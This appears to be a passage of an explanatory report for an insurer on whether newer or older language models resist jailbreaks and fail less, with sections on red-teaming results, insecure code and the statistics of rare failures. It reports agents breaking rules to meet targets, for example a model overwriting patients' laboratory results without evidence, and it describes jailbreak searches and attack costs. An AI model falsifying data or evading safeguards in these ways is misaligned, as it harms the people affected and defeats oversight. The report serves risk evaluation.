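Language models do not fit this pattern well. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines of code, correct them and check that the fault is gone, but the weakness a jailbreak exploits has no such location in the weights, and the rewording experiment shows how easily an attack can return after a repair. OpenBSD could also mature because 61% of its final code had not changed since before the study began. Retraining a model can change any of its behaviour, so there may be no old, well-tested part that stays the same. The filters around the model are more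 like ordinary software in this respect, because a provider can keep them when it replaces the weights.

Attackers may also break new models sooner after release than they break new programs, because they can use their experience of earlier models from the first day. The most effective jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected had been written for ChatGPT, but they succeeded on 91% of forbidden questions when the researchers tried them on PaLM 2, a Google model.

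Finally, the toy model weights all flaws equally. One universal jailbreak can matter more than the other 99 flaws together, and a developer could fix 36 minor flaws in a year without fixing that jailbreak. An insurer that hears how many jailbreaks its provider has fixed should ask how serious the remaining ones are.

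## Is an older model a safer choice than a new one?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day SPLX, a company that tests and protects other firms' AI systems, published results in which the older GPT-4o outscored GPT-5 by 97 to 55 out of 100 when both had SPLX's strongest protective instructions in their system prompts. Other researchers have since compared the two models, and some found that GPT-5 did better. Studies of successive models suggest that newer ones usually resist jailbreaks better and write more secure code. But a particular successor can be clearly worse than its predecessor at something a customer depends on.

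### The dispute over GPT-5

SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports how the models handled more than 1,000 attack scenarios in each of three set-ups: no system prompt, a short prompt with generic safety instructions, and a prompt that SPLX's own software had hardened against attack. The scenarios covered security (such as jailbreaks and prompt injections), safety (harmful content and misuse), trustworthiness (such as invented facts) and "business alignment", which means refusing off-topic tasks, not promoting competitors and not leaking information.

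| System prompt | Overall, GPT-5 / GPT-4o | Security, GPT-5 / GPT-4o | Safety, GPT-5 / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 29 | 2 / 82 | 14 / 20 |
| Basic | 57 / 81 | 43 / 52 | 57 / 95 |
| Hardened | 55 / 97 | 55 / 94 | 52 / 98 |

SPLX does not explain how it combines the categories into an overall score. The hardened prompt raised GPT-5's scores for security and business alignment but lowered its safety score by about six points, and the overall score fell. If the overall score is a fixed weighted average, safety must have more than twice the weight of security and business alignment combined. A firm mainly worried about prompt injection would therefore prefer the hardened prompt despite its lower overall score.

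The score of 11 is the least useful to a business because it comes from a test without instructions. The models had not been told which topics were off limits, so GPT-5 scored 2 for business alignment and GPT-4o scored 0. Oddly, GPT-4o's security score fell from 82 to 52 when SPLX added basic safety instructions. A buyer should ask to see the underlying answers before relying on such a score.

SPLX sells prompt hardening and runtime filters, so it benefits when unprotected models look dangerous. That interest doesn't explain why GPT-4o beat GPT-5, and showing that hardening did so little for GPT-5 doesn't help SPLX sell it. SPLX may have developed its hardening on older models and had only a day to adapt it.

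OpenAI and Microsoft had described GPT-5 very differently from how SPLX did. According to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), Microsoft's testers found that it had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model, including against attempts to generate malware and automate fraud. OpenAI's system card reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. Asked about SPLX's findings, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-5 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, but the reply CyberScoop printed included no score. Neither the hours of testing nor the benchmark directly addresses SPLX's findings, because the hours measure effort and a jailbreak benchmark does not show whether a claims assistant will stay on topic.

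### The same two models in other tests

*aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, ranked the two models in the opposite order on jailbreaks. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o against all three of the suite's attack methods. The gap was widest for the adaptive attack, where GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 5. Takemoto's study of GPT-3.5, by contrast, had found little or no progress against adaptive attacks.

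Two other studies tested models for harmful answers and insecure code. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used 726 prompts written by 26 professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. Half the prompts included an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. The researchers sent all the prompts to older and newer models from four developers, and people rated the answers for harm. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) had 32 models complete 119 short programming tasks 100 times each, then ran every program to see whether it worked and whether it withstood an attack.

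| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score with hardened prompt (SPLX) | 97 | 55 | GPT-4o |
| Jailbreak robustness score (*aiXamine*) | 51 | 90 | GPT-5 |
| Harmful answers, text prompts (Ford and colleagues) | 30% | 26% | GPT-5, slightly |
| Harmful answers, prompts with images (Ford and colleagues) | 9% | 27% | GPT-4o |
| Programs that worked but were insecure (Santos de Moura and colleagues) | about 30% | about 10% | GPT-5 |

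Most of these results can be true together because they concern different tasks. An insurer whose customers upload photographs of damaged cars has reason to worry about the image result, while an insurer that uses the model to write software would gain from switching. SPLX and *aiXamine* do conflict, since both tested jailbreaks. Differences in their attacks, system prompts or grading could explain this. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer where earlier models would have refused, and a judge that counts only refusals as safe might mark such an answer as a failure. On jailbreaks, *aiXamine* is more informative because it reports a separate score for each named attack method.

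The results from Ford and colleagues are less certain than the study's 82,256 ratings might suggest. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained any harm. The groups of raters also differed, with 17 people judging the older models and 12 the newer ones, so stricter raters could account for some of the change. The paper gives two conflicting sets of rates for the older models, and the table above uses the set from the appendix. In the other set, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on text as well.

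In the appendix figures, Claude's overall rate rose from 9% for Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Sonnet 4.5. The rate fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, which probably explains part of the rise in their rates. Customers may welcome this, but some of the lost refusals had prevented harm.

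Claude's rate doubled but was still the lowest of the four newer models, and about a third of the older Pixtral's. The choice of developer therefore mattered more in this study than the choice of generation. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) also found that the ranking of developers stayed the same across generations. The prompt explained even more of the variation than the model did, so a firm has good reason to test with its own requests.

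### Agents under pressure to meet a target

Jailbreak tests cover cases where someone is trying to misuse the model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that break rules on their own initiative to meet a target. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent works with files and software tools. Each scenario is worded in two ways, either telling the agent to achieve a result or only giving it an incentive to do so.

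In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model, MiniMax M2.7, treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them. An insurer could face a similar failure if it told an agent that 95% of claims files must be complete by Friday.

The researchers compared nine recent models with their predecessors from 2025. Four language models judged each run, although none judged its own runs. The table shows the share of runs they rated as intentional violations.

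| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Change larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
| Qwen (small) 3 to 3.6 | 39.2% | 43.8% | No |
| Kimi K2 (0905) to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | No, but average severity fell |
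| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | No, but average severity fell |
| Qwen (large) 3 to 3.6 | 35.4% | 28.8% | No |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | No, but average severity fell |

Violation rates fell in five model families and rose in four, but only two of the nine changes were larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. With about 80 runs per model, the benchmark can detect only large changes, so it can't show whether most of the newer models are better, worse or the same.

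For OpenAI's customers, the rise in violation rate from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 is good evidence that an upgrade can make an agent less trustworthy under pressure. But it isn't a reason to prefer older models in general, because a firm that switched from Gemini 3.0 Pro to GPT-5.5 would have cut its violation rate on this benchmark by more than half.

It is less clear how well the results apply to an insurer's agent. The scenarios are artificial, nobody checked the judges' ratings by hand, and small differences in context had large effects. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing results for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% of runs on a very similar task for a grant renewal.

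### Four generations of Gemma

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so outsiders can attack every generation without filters around it. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used software that starts from a list of harmful requests, tries many variations and keeps those that work best. He ran the search three times against each of four generations and measured the share of surviving attacks that produced a harmful answer.

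The average was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. A customer who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have got a more vulnerable model, but one who then stayed on Gemma 3 would have missed the largest improvement.

All three Gemma 3 results were higher than any result for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few to rule out chance. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those, one group has all the highest results. Two models that didn't differ would therefore be completely separated 10% of the time, so Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. Gemma 3 also did worst in a simpler test without the search, which makes a real decline more likely.

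The generations also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 was the first that could read images. Mitra suspects that adding images disrupted earlier safety training, though Gemma 4 reads images too and did better. The success rate for cybercrime fell from 83.3% in Gemma 3 to 1.9% in Gemma 4, but the rate for misinformation was still 52.8% in Gemma 4.

The study also shows that measured attack success rates depend on how answers are graded. Its first version counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, which made the rates two to three times higher than under the later, stricter rule. The generations ranked in the same order under both rules. Even under the stricter rule, a larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the study's judge had labelled harmful.

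### More secure code, with some old mistakes back

Code written by language models has improved more consistently. Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families through three releases each, and in every family the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first did. Even so, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the programs the newest flagships wrote on a single attempt worked but failed the security test.

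Programs that work but are insecure are the dangerous ones, because a developer who sees code working may not look for a hidden flaw. Their share falls only if security improves faster than the ability to write working code. The share of working programs from Google's flagship model rose from 69% to 94%, but security improved by about as much, so the share that worked but were insecure barely changed.

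The newest models also reintroduced some weaknesses. On one task, earlier models used a plain text search, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a more flexible tool that an attacker could overload. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakness types the researchers examined most closely. Even OpenAI's flagship had stopped improving on the overall measure. About 10% of GPT-5's programs worked but were insecure, compared with 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

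Each task involved a single function, and the researchers did not ask for secure code in the prompts. They also reused an earlier study's results for the oldest Google and OpenAI models. The trend is still fairly convincing because it appears in all seven families, but a firm should rerun its security checks each time it upgrades a coding model.

### How long does an expert need to break a model?

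The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding one took about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later model, roughly a 40-fold increase.

The UK government described this as an improvement "between model generations". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says only that the models came out six months apart and that the figure concerns biological misuse. AISI has not named the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether one replaced the other or whether they came from the same developer. The experts needed only ten minutes because they used a public attack they already knew, so the increase partly reflects whether a developer had blocked a known attack.

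The time a jailbreak takes depends at least as much on what the attacker wants. Davies reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for requests involving biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The insurer's main worries, such as fraud and leaked medical records, may well belong to the second group. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

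According to Davies, the gains came mainly from deliberate investment in classifiers and safety training. In a public attack competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and capability explained about 10% of the variation. A new model from a developer that invests little in safeguards may therefore be easier to break than an older one from a developer that invests a lot.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found large differences in how well models on sale at the same time resisted jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000. Because the attacks all used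 public techniques, the result shows which developers had dealt with known problems. A more inventive attacker might still jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What an older model's record is worth

An old model's users know many of its faults. If the insurer knows that its model confuses the date of an accident with the date of the claim, it can check those dates. Its staff have also spent months adjusting the system prompt, and that work may not carry over to a new model. If the assistant has handled a million requests, its incident log lists failures that occurred in the insurer's own work, which no published benchmark can show.

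A new model can also lack fixes that its predecessor had. CyberScoop reported that many of the weaknesses outsiders found in GPT-5 in its first five days had already been discovered and patched in older models. The security firm NeuralTrust jailbroke GPT-5 partly by using a technique from June, two months before the model's release.

But a model with a good record can still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that a newly found jailbreak worked on Claude Opus 4.6 and older models still on sale, but not on Opus 4.7 or later ones. A firm that had kept Opus 4.6 because of its clean record would have been exposed. The case shows that a provider can go on selling a model without the protection its newer models have. It involved only one method and one developer's models, so it does not show that Opus 4.7 is safer against every attack.

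A customer who keeps an old snapshot gets none of the safety training that goes into later weights, and the provider may improve the filters on its newest models first. Before deciding to keep its older version, the insurer should ask whether new classifiers also cover that version and whether the provider still fixes jailbreaks reported against it.

An older model's clean record also becomes weaker evidence of safety as attackers get better tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. It seems reasonable to apply the same caution to an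 assistant whose clean record dates from a time when attackers had weaker models.

### Separating age from what comes with it

Newer models are usually more capable, and greater capability can make a model more or less safe. Some weak models resist complicated jailbreaks only because they cannot follow the instructions. *JailMeter* tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found lower success rates for newer models overall, but also for some smaller models that gave muddled or off-target answers. A firm that chose one of these smaller models for its low attack success rate might also get muddled answers in ordinary work.

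A more capable model can do more damage when it fails. AISI ran its network test without the cyberattack safeguards that public versions have, so an attacker who removed those safeguards with a jailbreak would get far more help from GPT-6.2 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. The insurer's own exposure depends more on which systems the assistant can access.

Attackers' attention also varies with a model's age. A famous new model attracts many testers in its first week, so its faults become public quickly and can make it look worse than a neglected older model. Over time, people accumulate attacks on the older model, but these may be of little use against its successor. When Mitra replayed attacks developed for one Gemma generation on another, only 1.4 to 7.9% produced harmful answers. But Shen and colleagues found that a jailbreak written for ChatGPT worked very well on a Google model. The way the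 attacks were made may explain the difference, since software had fitted Mitra's closely to one model, while people had written the ChatGPT jailbreak in general terms.

Developers may also have trained newer models on the tests that researchers use to compare them. *SoK* (2026), a review of models from 2023 to 2025, found that recent reasoning models resisted attacks much better than earlier ones. Attacks succeeded about 17% of the time against the best two, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although some attacks that were spread over several messages still worked more than half the time. *SoK* also reports two experiments that checked whether newer models did well because they had seen its benchmark in training.

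*aiXamine* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. A small Qwen 3.5 model (9 billion parameters) scored 98.8 for jailbreak robustness, slightly above Claude 4.5 and well above GPT-5. Qwen 3.5 may be that resistant to jailbreaks. But in the code study, the larger Qwen 3.5 models made one common web security mistake almost every time, so a near-perfect jailbreak score is weak evidence about the model's other behaviour.

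A developer's new model can be easier to jailbreak than its immediate predecessor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An adaptive search succeeded at similar rates against Fable 5 (9.7%) and its successor, Fable 5.1 (12.1%), but single persuasive messages succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8, the least capable of the three, fell between them on both measures, so the order followed neither age nor capability.

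### Retirement dates

Providers retire models, so a customer can keep an old one indefinitely only by running a copy of public weights itself. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but decided to keep it available, partly because many users found it particularly compelling. A claims department cannot count on a similar exception.

The insurer has to start testing a replacement before its current model is close to retirement. Suppose the model retires in nine months, testing takes two months, and the insurer wants to be able to switch back for two months after the change. It must then start testing within five months. If it waits until the last month, it will have to accept the new model's faults because it will have no old model to return to.

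Waiting helps only if the insurer learns more about the new model while it waits. It could spend the five months collecting reports of the new model's failures and testing each update on its own saved requests, alongside the engineering work that any switch requires. If it does neither, it will know no more about the new model when the old one retires. And if the provider has released another version by then, the insurer may have to move up two generations at once, and it won't know which one introduced a fault.

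## How much testing shows that a failure is rare enough?

Suppose the insurer tests a replacement model on 1,000 claims tasks before its old model is retired, and finds no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 serious failures a day at 10,000 tasks a day. The insurer needs to test many more tasks to show that failures are rarer than that, and the result applies only to the kind of use and the version of the service that it tested.

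### The rule of three

If every task has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance that n tasks in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. The insurer wants the highest failure rate that would still give it a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an insurer sees no failures in n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the insurer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than 3/n.

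If one of n tasks fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n. At that rate, the insurer would have a 5% chance of seeing no more than one failure.

| Tasks tested | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure | Failures a day at those bounds, with 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 100 or 158 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 30 or 47 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.047% | 3 or 5 |
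| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 1 or 2 |

A good model can fail such a test by bad luck. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs 30,000 tasks without a failure. A model with a tenth of that failure rate, 1 in 100,000, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test. After one failure, the insurer could continue to about 47,000 tasks and accept the model if it doesn't fail again. But this extension also raises the probability of accepting a model whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, from 5% to almost 8%. A firm should therefore set its rule for stopping before it sees any results.

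### Comparing two versions

It takes far more tasks to show that a new version fails more often than the old one. If the failure rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of tasks needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For a rise from 1 to 2 failures in 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000 tasks per version. The insurer would then expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. A rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 tasks per version to detect, because failures accumulate much faster.

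If the insurer split 10,000 tasks a day equally between the two versions, the larger comparison would take 47 days. A firm with 1,000 tasks a day would need 15 months, and the developer might retire the model before then. Such a firm can realistically look only for larger changes. Detecting a tenfold rise, from 1 to 10 failures in 10,000 tasks, takes roughly 11,000 tasks per version.

### When 1,000 tasks are not 1,000 tests

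These formulas treat every task as separate evidence. Suppose the insurer makes its 1,000 tasks by writing ten variations on each of 100 claims. If success depends mostly on the claim, the insurer has run closer to 100 separate tests, and the upper bound after a clean run is about 3% instead of 0.3%. When every task succeeds, the results can't show how much the variations resemble one another, so the cautious choice is to count distinct claims.

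Repeating one prompt measures how often that prompt fails but gives little information about other prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with public weights on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, 0.3% to 16.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. After 10,000 answers to each request, 17.9% to 99.5% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were both at 1.6% on the single-answer test but reached 74.0% and 63.9% after 10,000 answers.

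Some of those answers may have been harmless. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 safe answers about 63% of the time. But the judge flagged none of one model's answers to 82% of the requests, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the much larger increases for other models.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the grader misses some failures. If the grader catches a share c of failures, a run of n tasks with no flags gives an upper bound of about 3/(c × n) on the failure rate. For a grader that catches 60% of failures, the upper bound after 1,000 unflagged tasks is about 0.5%.

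### Severity and the acceptable rate

The insurer could probably accept 30 clumsily worded letters a day, but not 30 that reveal another customer's medical details, so it needs a separate limit for each kind of failure.

If the firm will accept one such disclosure a year, the limit is one in 3.65 million tasks. The rule of three then requires about 11 million tasks without a disclosure, or three years of full traffic. The time needed is the same at any volume, so a firm that relies on live use needs three years without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once a year.

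Self-driving cars pose the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

Counting a milder and more common event can shorten the test. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a comment on that report, proposed counting crashes rather than deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from killing anyone. By Bishop's reading of the report's graph, 1 million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could together drive that far in a year.

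The insurer could similarly count how often a final check catches another customer's details in a letter before it is posted. That count is a good guide to actual disclosures only if the check keeps catching the same share of these errors, so the insurer would also have to test the check with planted errors.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Researchers have also tried to learn more from each test. Deployment simulation, in which a new model answers old conversations, gives realistic tasks but still misses failures that are too rare for its sample. Angell and colleagues make the failures more common and then correct for having done so. They alter the model's internal activity while it runs to create an unsafe version, and collect answers from that. Each harmful answer then counts as

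weight = probability that the original model writes it / probability that the unsafe version writes it

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure rate. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But it requires the model's weights, so for most commercial models only the provider could run it.

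In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of their sampling to partly written answers that appear likely to end in failure. Such estimates need checking at very low failure rates, where they would be most useful. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing methods can be biased at these rates or wrongly estimate a rate of zero, which a buyer might mistake for perfect safety.

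*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by Anthropic researchers and others, predicts how risky the worst requests will be when a model receives many more requests. The researchers first estimate each request's chance of producing a bad answer, then look at how that chance grows among the riskiest requests as the sample gets larger.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.03% chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. The natural logarithms of those chances are about −8 and −4. If the logarithm keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be −2 for the riskiest in 10,000 (a 14% chance) and −1 for the riskiest in 100,000 (37%). The method fits this trend to the ten riskiest requests in the sample and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

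Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That makes them useful as warnings but imprecise, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the sample sizes tested, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the chance of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer.

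The insurer could try a small version by running each saved request many times through an ordinary service. The forecast would assume that future requests resemble the saved ones and that nobody adjusts their requests in response to the model's answers.

### Reporting an attacker's effort

If one wording in a million makes the assistant approve a false claim, honest customers will almost never use it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every time. Rewording can also greatly raise the risk without an attack. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

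A failure rate from ordinary use should therefore be reported with the *attack effort*, which is the number of attempts, the time and the money that an adaptive attack took. Money matters most for automated searches. A fraudster who expects $5,000 from a false claim could justify spending $58, as the search that broke Grok 4.5 did, but not the $14,000 spent on the search that failed against Claude Fable 5, unless a successful attack would work many times.

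The failed search shows only that a successful one would have cost more than $14,000. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with *survival analysis*. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied the method to jailbreaks by treating the number of attempts before the first success as the survival time. The share of prompts that a model still resists after t attempts is

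S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − prompts that succeed on attempt t / prompts not yet successful)

Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to three small models, repeating each one word for word until it worked or had failed ten times.

| Model | Still resisted after 5 attempts | Still resisted after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than the other two models, whose results differed by no more than chance would explain. Prompts that worked on Phi-3 Mini mostly worked in early attempts. Every attempt started a new conversation with the same weights, so earlier attempts could not have weakened its safeguards, although Topol suggests that the first six attempts are a critical window in which they weaken.

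A mixture of easy and hard prompts would produce the same pattern. If half the prompts have a 40% chance of working on each attempt and the rest never work, 20% will succeed on the first attempt. Most of the easy prompts will have succeeded before the fifth attempt, so fewer than 5% of the remaining prompts will succeed on that attempt.

The study is preliminary. Its judge's labels differed from human labels in 17.1% of the cases Topol used to check it, the wording of the attacks never changed, and the study measured attackers' effort only in attempts. The format would still suit larger tests, because a curve over hours or dollars would show how much protection remains against attackers with different budgets.

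### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers have long debated when a record of past operation makes software *proven in use*, meaning that it can be trusted in a new job. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) examines how IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, handles claims that software is proven in use. Supporting a claim that software fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 uses without failure for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%.

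Ladkin and Littlewood accept these figures only if the probability of failure stays constant, the records include every failure, nothing left over from one use affects the next, and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones.

They show why similar inputs are not enough with the example of software that has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Past users never entered the combination of inputs that switches this mode on, so the software has a perfect record. But it will fail repeatedly for a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination. Likewise, a claims assistant that has handled a million motor claims without failing could fail on home insurance claims if their forms contain something it has never had to handle.

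The record may also depend on something nobody knew about. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. An insurer's good record could similarly depend on a provider's filter that the insurer doesn't know about.

No claims assistant will meet these conditions exactly. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote about critical equipment, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, and an insurer can reasonably accept weaker evidence for an assistant that drafts letters. The insurer should still treat the calculated bound as the best case.

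For the most critical equipment, even a failure-free test would have to run too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

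Repairing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as engineers removed faults. They projected that the program would reach the target after the 23rd repair, but finding that last fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that matter at such low failure rates almost never appear in testing.

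The insurer's goals are less demanding, and it can run test tasks much faster than real ones arrive. It could put 30,000 saved tasks through a model overnight, if it can also mark the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited a similar argument they had made two decades earlier. They found that cheap computing now lets engineers simulate enormous numbers of tests, so the remaining doubt is more often about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the results are judged correctly.

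They also reject the idea that one numerical limit on what testing can show applies to every system. When the evidence falls short of a requirement, they prefer openly setting a looser one, as a decision about acceptable risk, to claiming that good engineering practice has met the strict one. For example, an insurer that cannot show that its model makes fewer than one medical disclosure a year could say so and keep a person or a separate check between the model and the customer.

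### When evidence expires

Evidence about a service expires when something it depended on changes. How much the insurer has to repeat depends on which part changed.

| Change | Evidence that mostly survives | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tests of the bare model and of the classifiers alone | The insurer's own tasks, including refusals and staying within the authorised task |
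| Classifier | Quality of answers to requests that both the old and new classifiers allow | Attacks, and legitimate requests that the new classifier might block |
| Tool | Tasks for which the model has no use for the tool | Tasks that could use it, and resistance to hostile instructions in what it returns |
| Snapshot | Controls outside the model, such as a payment limit | Everything that measured the model's behaviour |

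The saved tasks themselves remain useful after any of these changes. Rerunning some from the second column is also sensible, because a new tool comes with new instructions that the model reads even when it doesn't use the tool. Evidence can also expire when the insurer's own work changes, even if the provider changes nothing.

Frequent changes limit how low a failure rate live use can show. If a relevant part of the service changes every week and the insurer restarts the count each time, a week without failures shows only that the service probably averages fewer than three failures a week, however many tasks it handles. To show a lower rate, the insurer has to run a large set of saved tasks between changes or assume that some changes made no difference.

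Testing would be harder if the model learned while people used it. Today's large language models generally have fixed weights between updates, so users can receive the same version that testers examined. With *continual learning*, the weights would keep changing in response to users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how this could weaken a model's refusals even if nobody attacks it. If most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, a model that learns from their satisfaction may learn to give in whenever someone objects.

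The rule of three would no longer apply, because the failure rate p would not be constant. If the rate doubled every month, it would be 64 times as high after six months, and the tasks completed without failure in the first week would provide almost no evidence about it. If the model were retested constantly, it might learn from the tests how to pass them.

An assistant that remembers past chats or looks up documents keeps the same weights, and someone can delete a harmful memory or document. But memory still breaks Ladkin and Littlewood's condition that nothing carries over between uses. The insurer should therefore test the assistant both with an empty memory and with the kind of memory it would have after months of work.

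In January 2026, the Oxford essay judged that continual learning had not arrived at scale in frontier models and was probably still some way off. It proposes limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, logs of what it has learned, and retesting when it drifts too far, but concedes that none is fully developed. Until they are, an insurer considering a model that learns from its staff could ask the provider to save each update as a numbered snapshot. It could then keep using the previous snapshot until the new one passes its tests.

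## How do developers widen access in stages?

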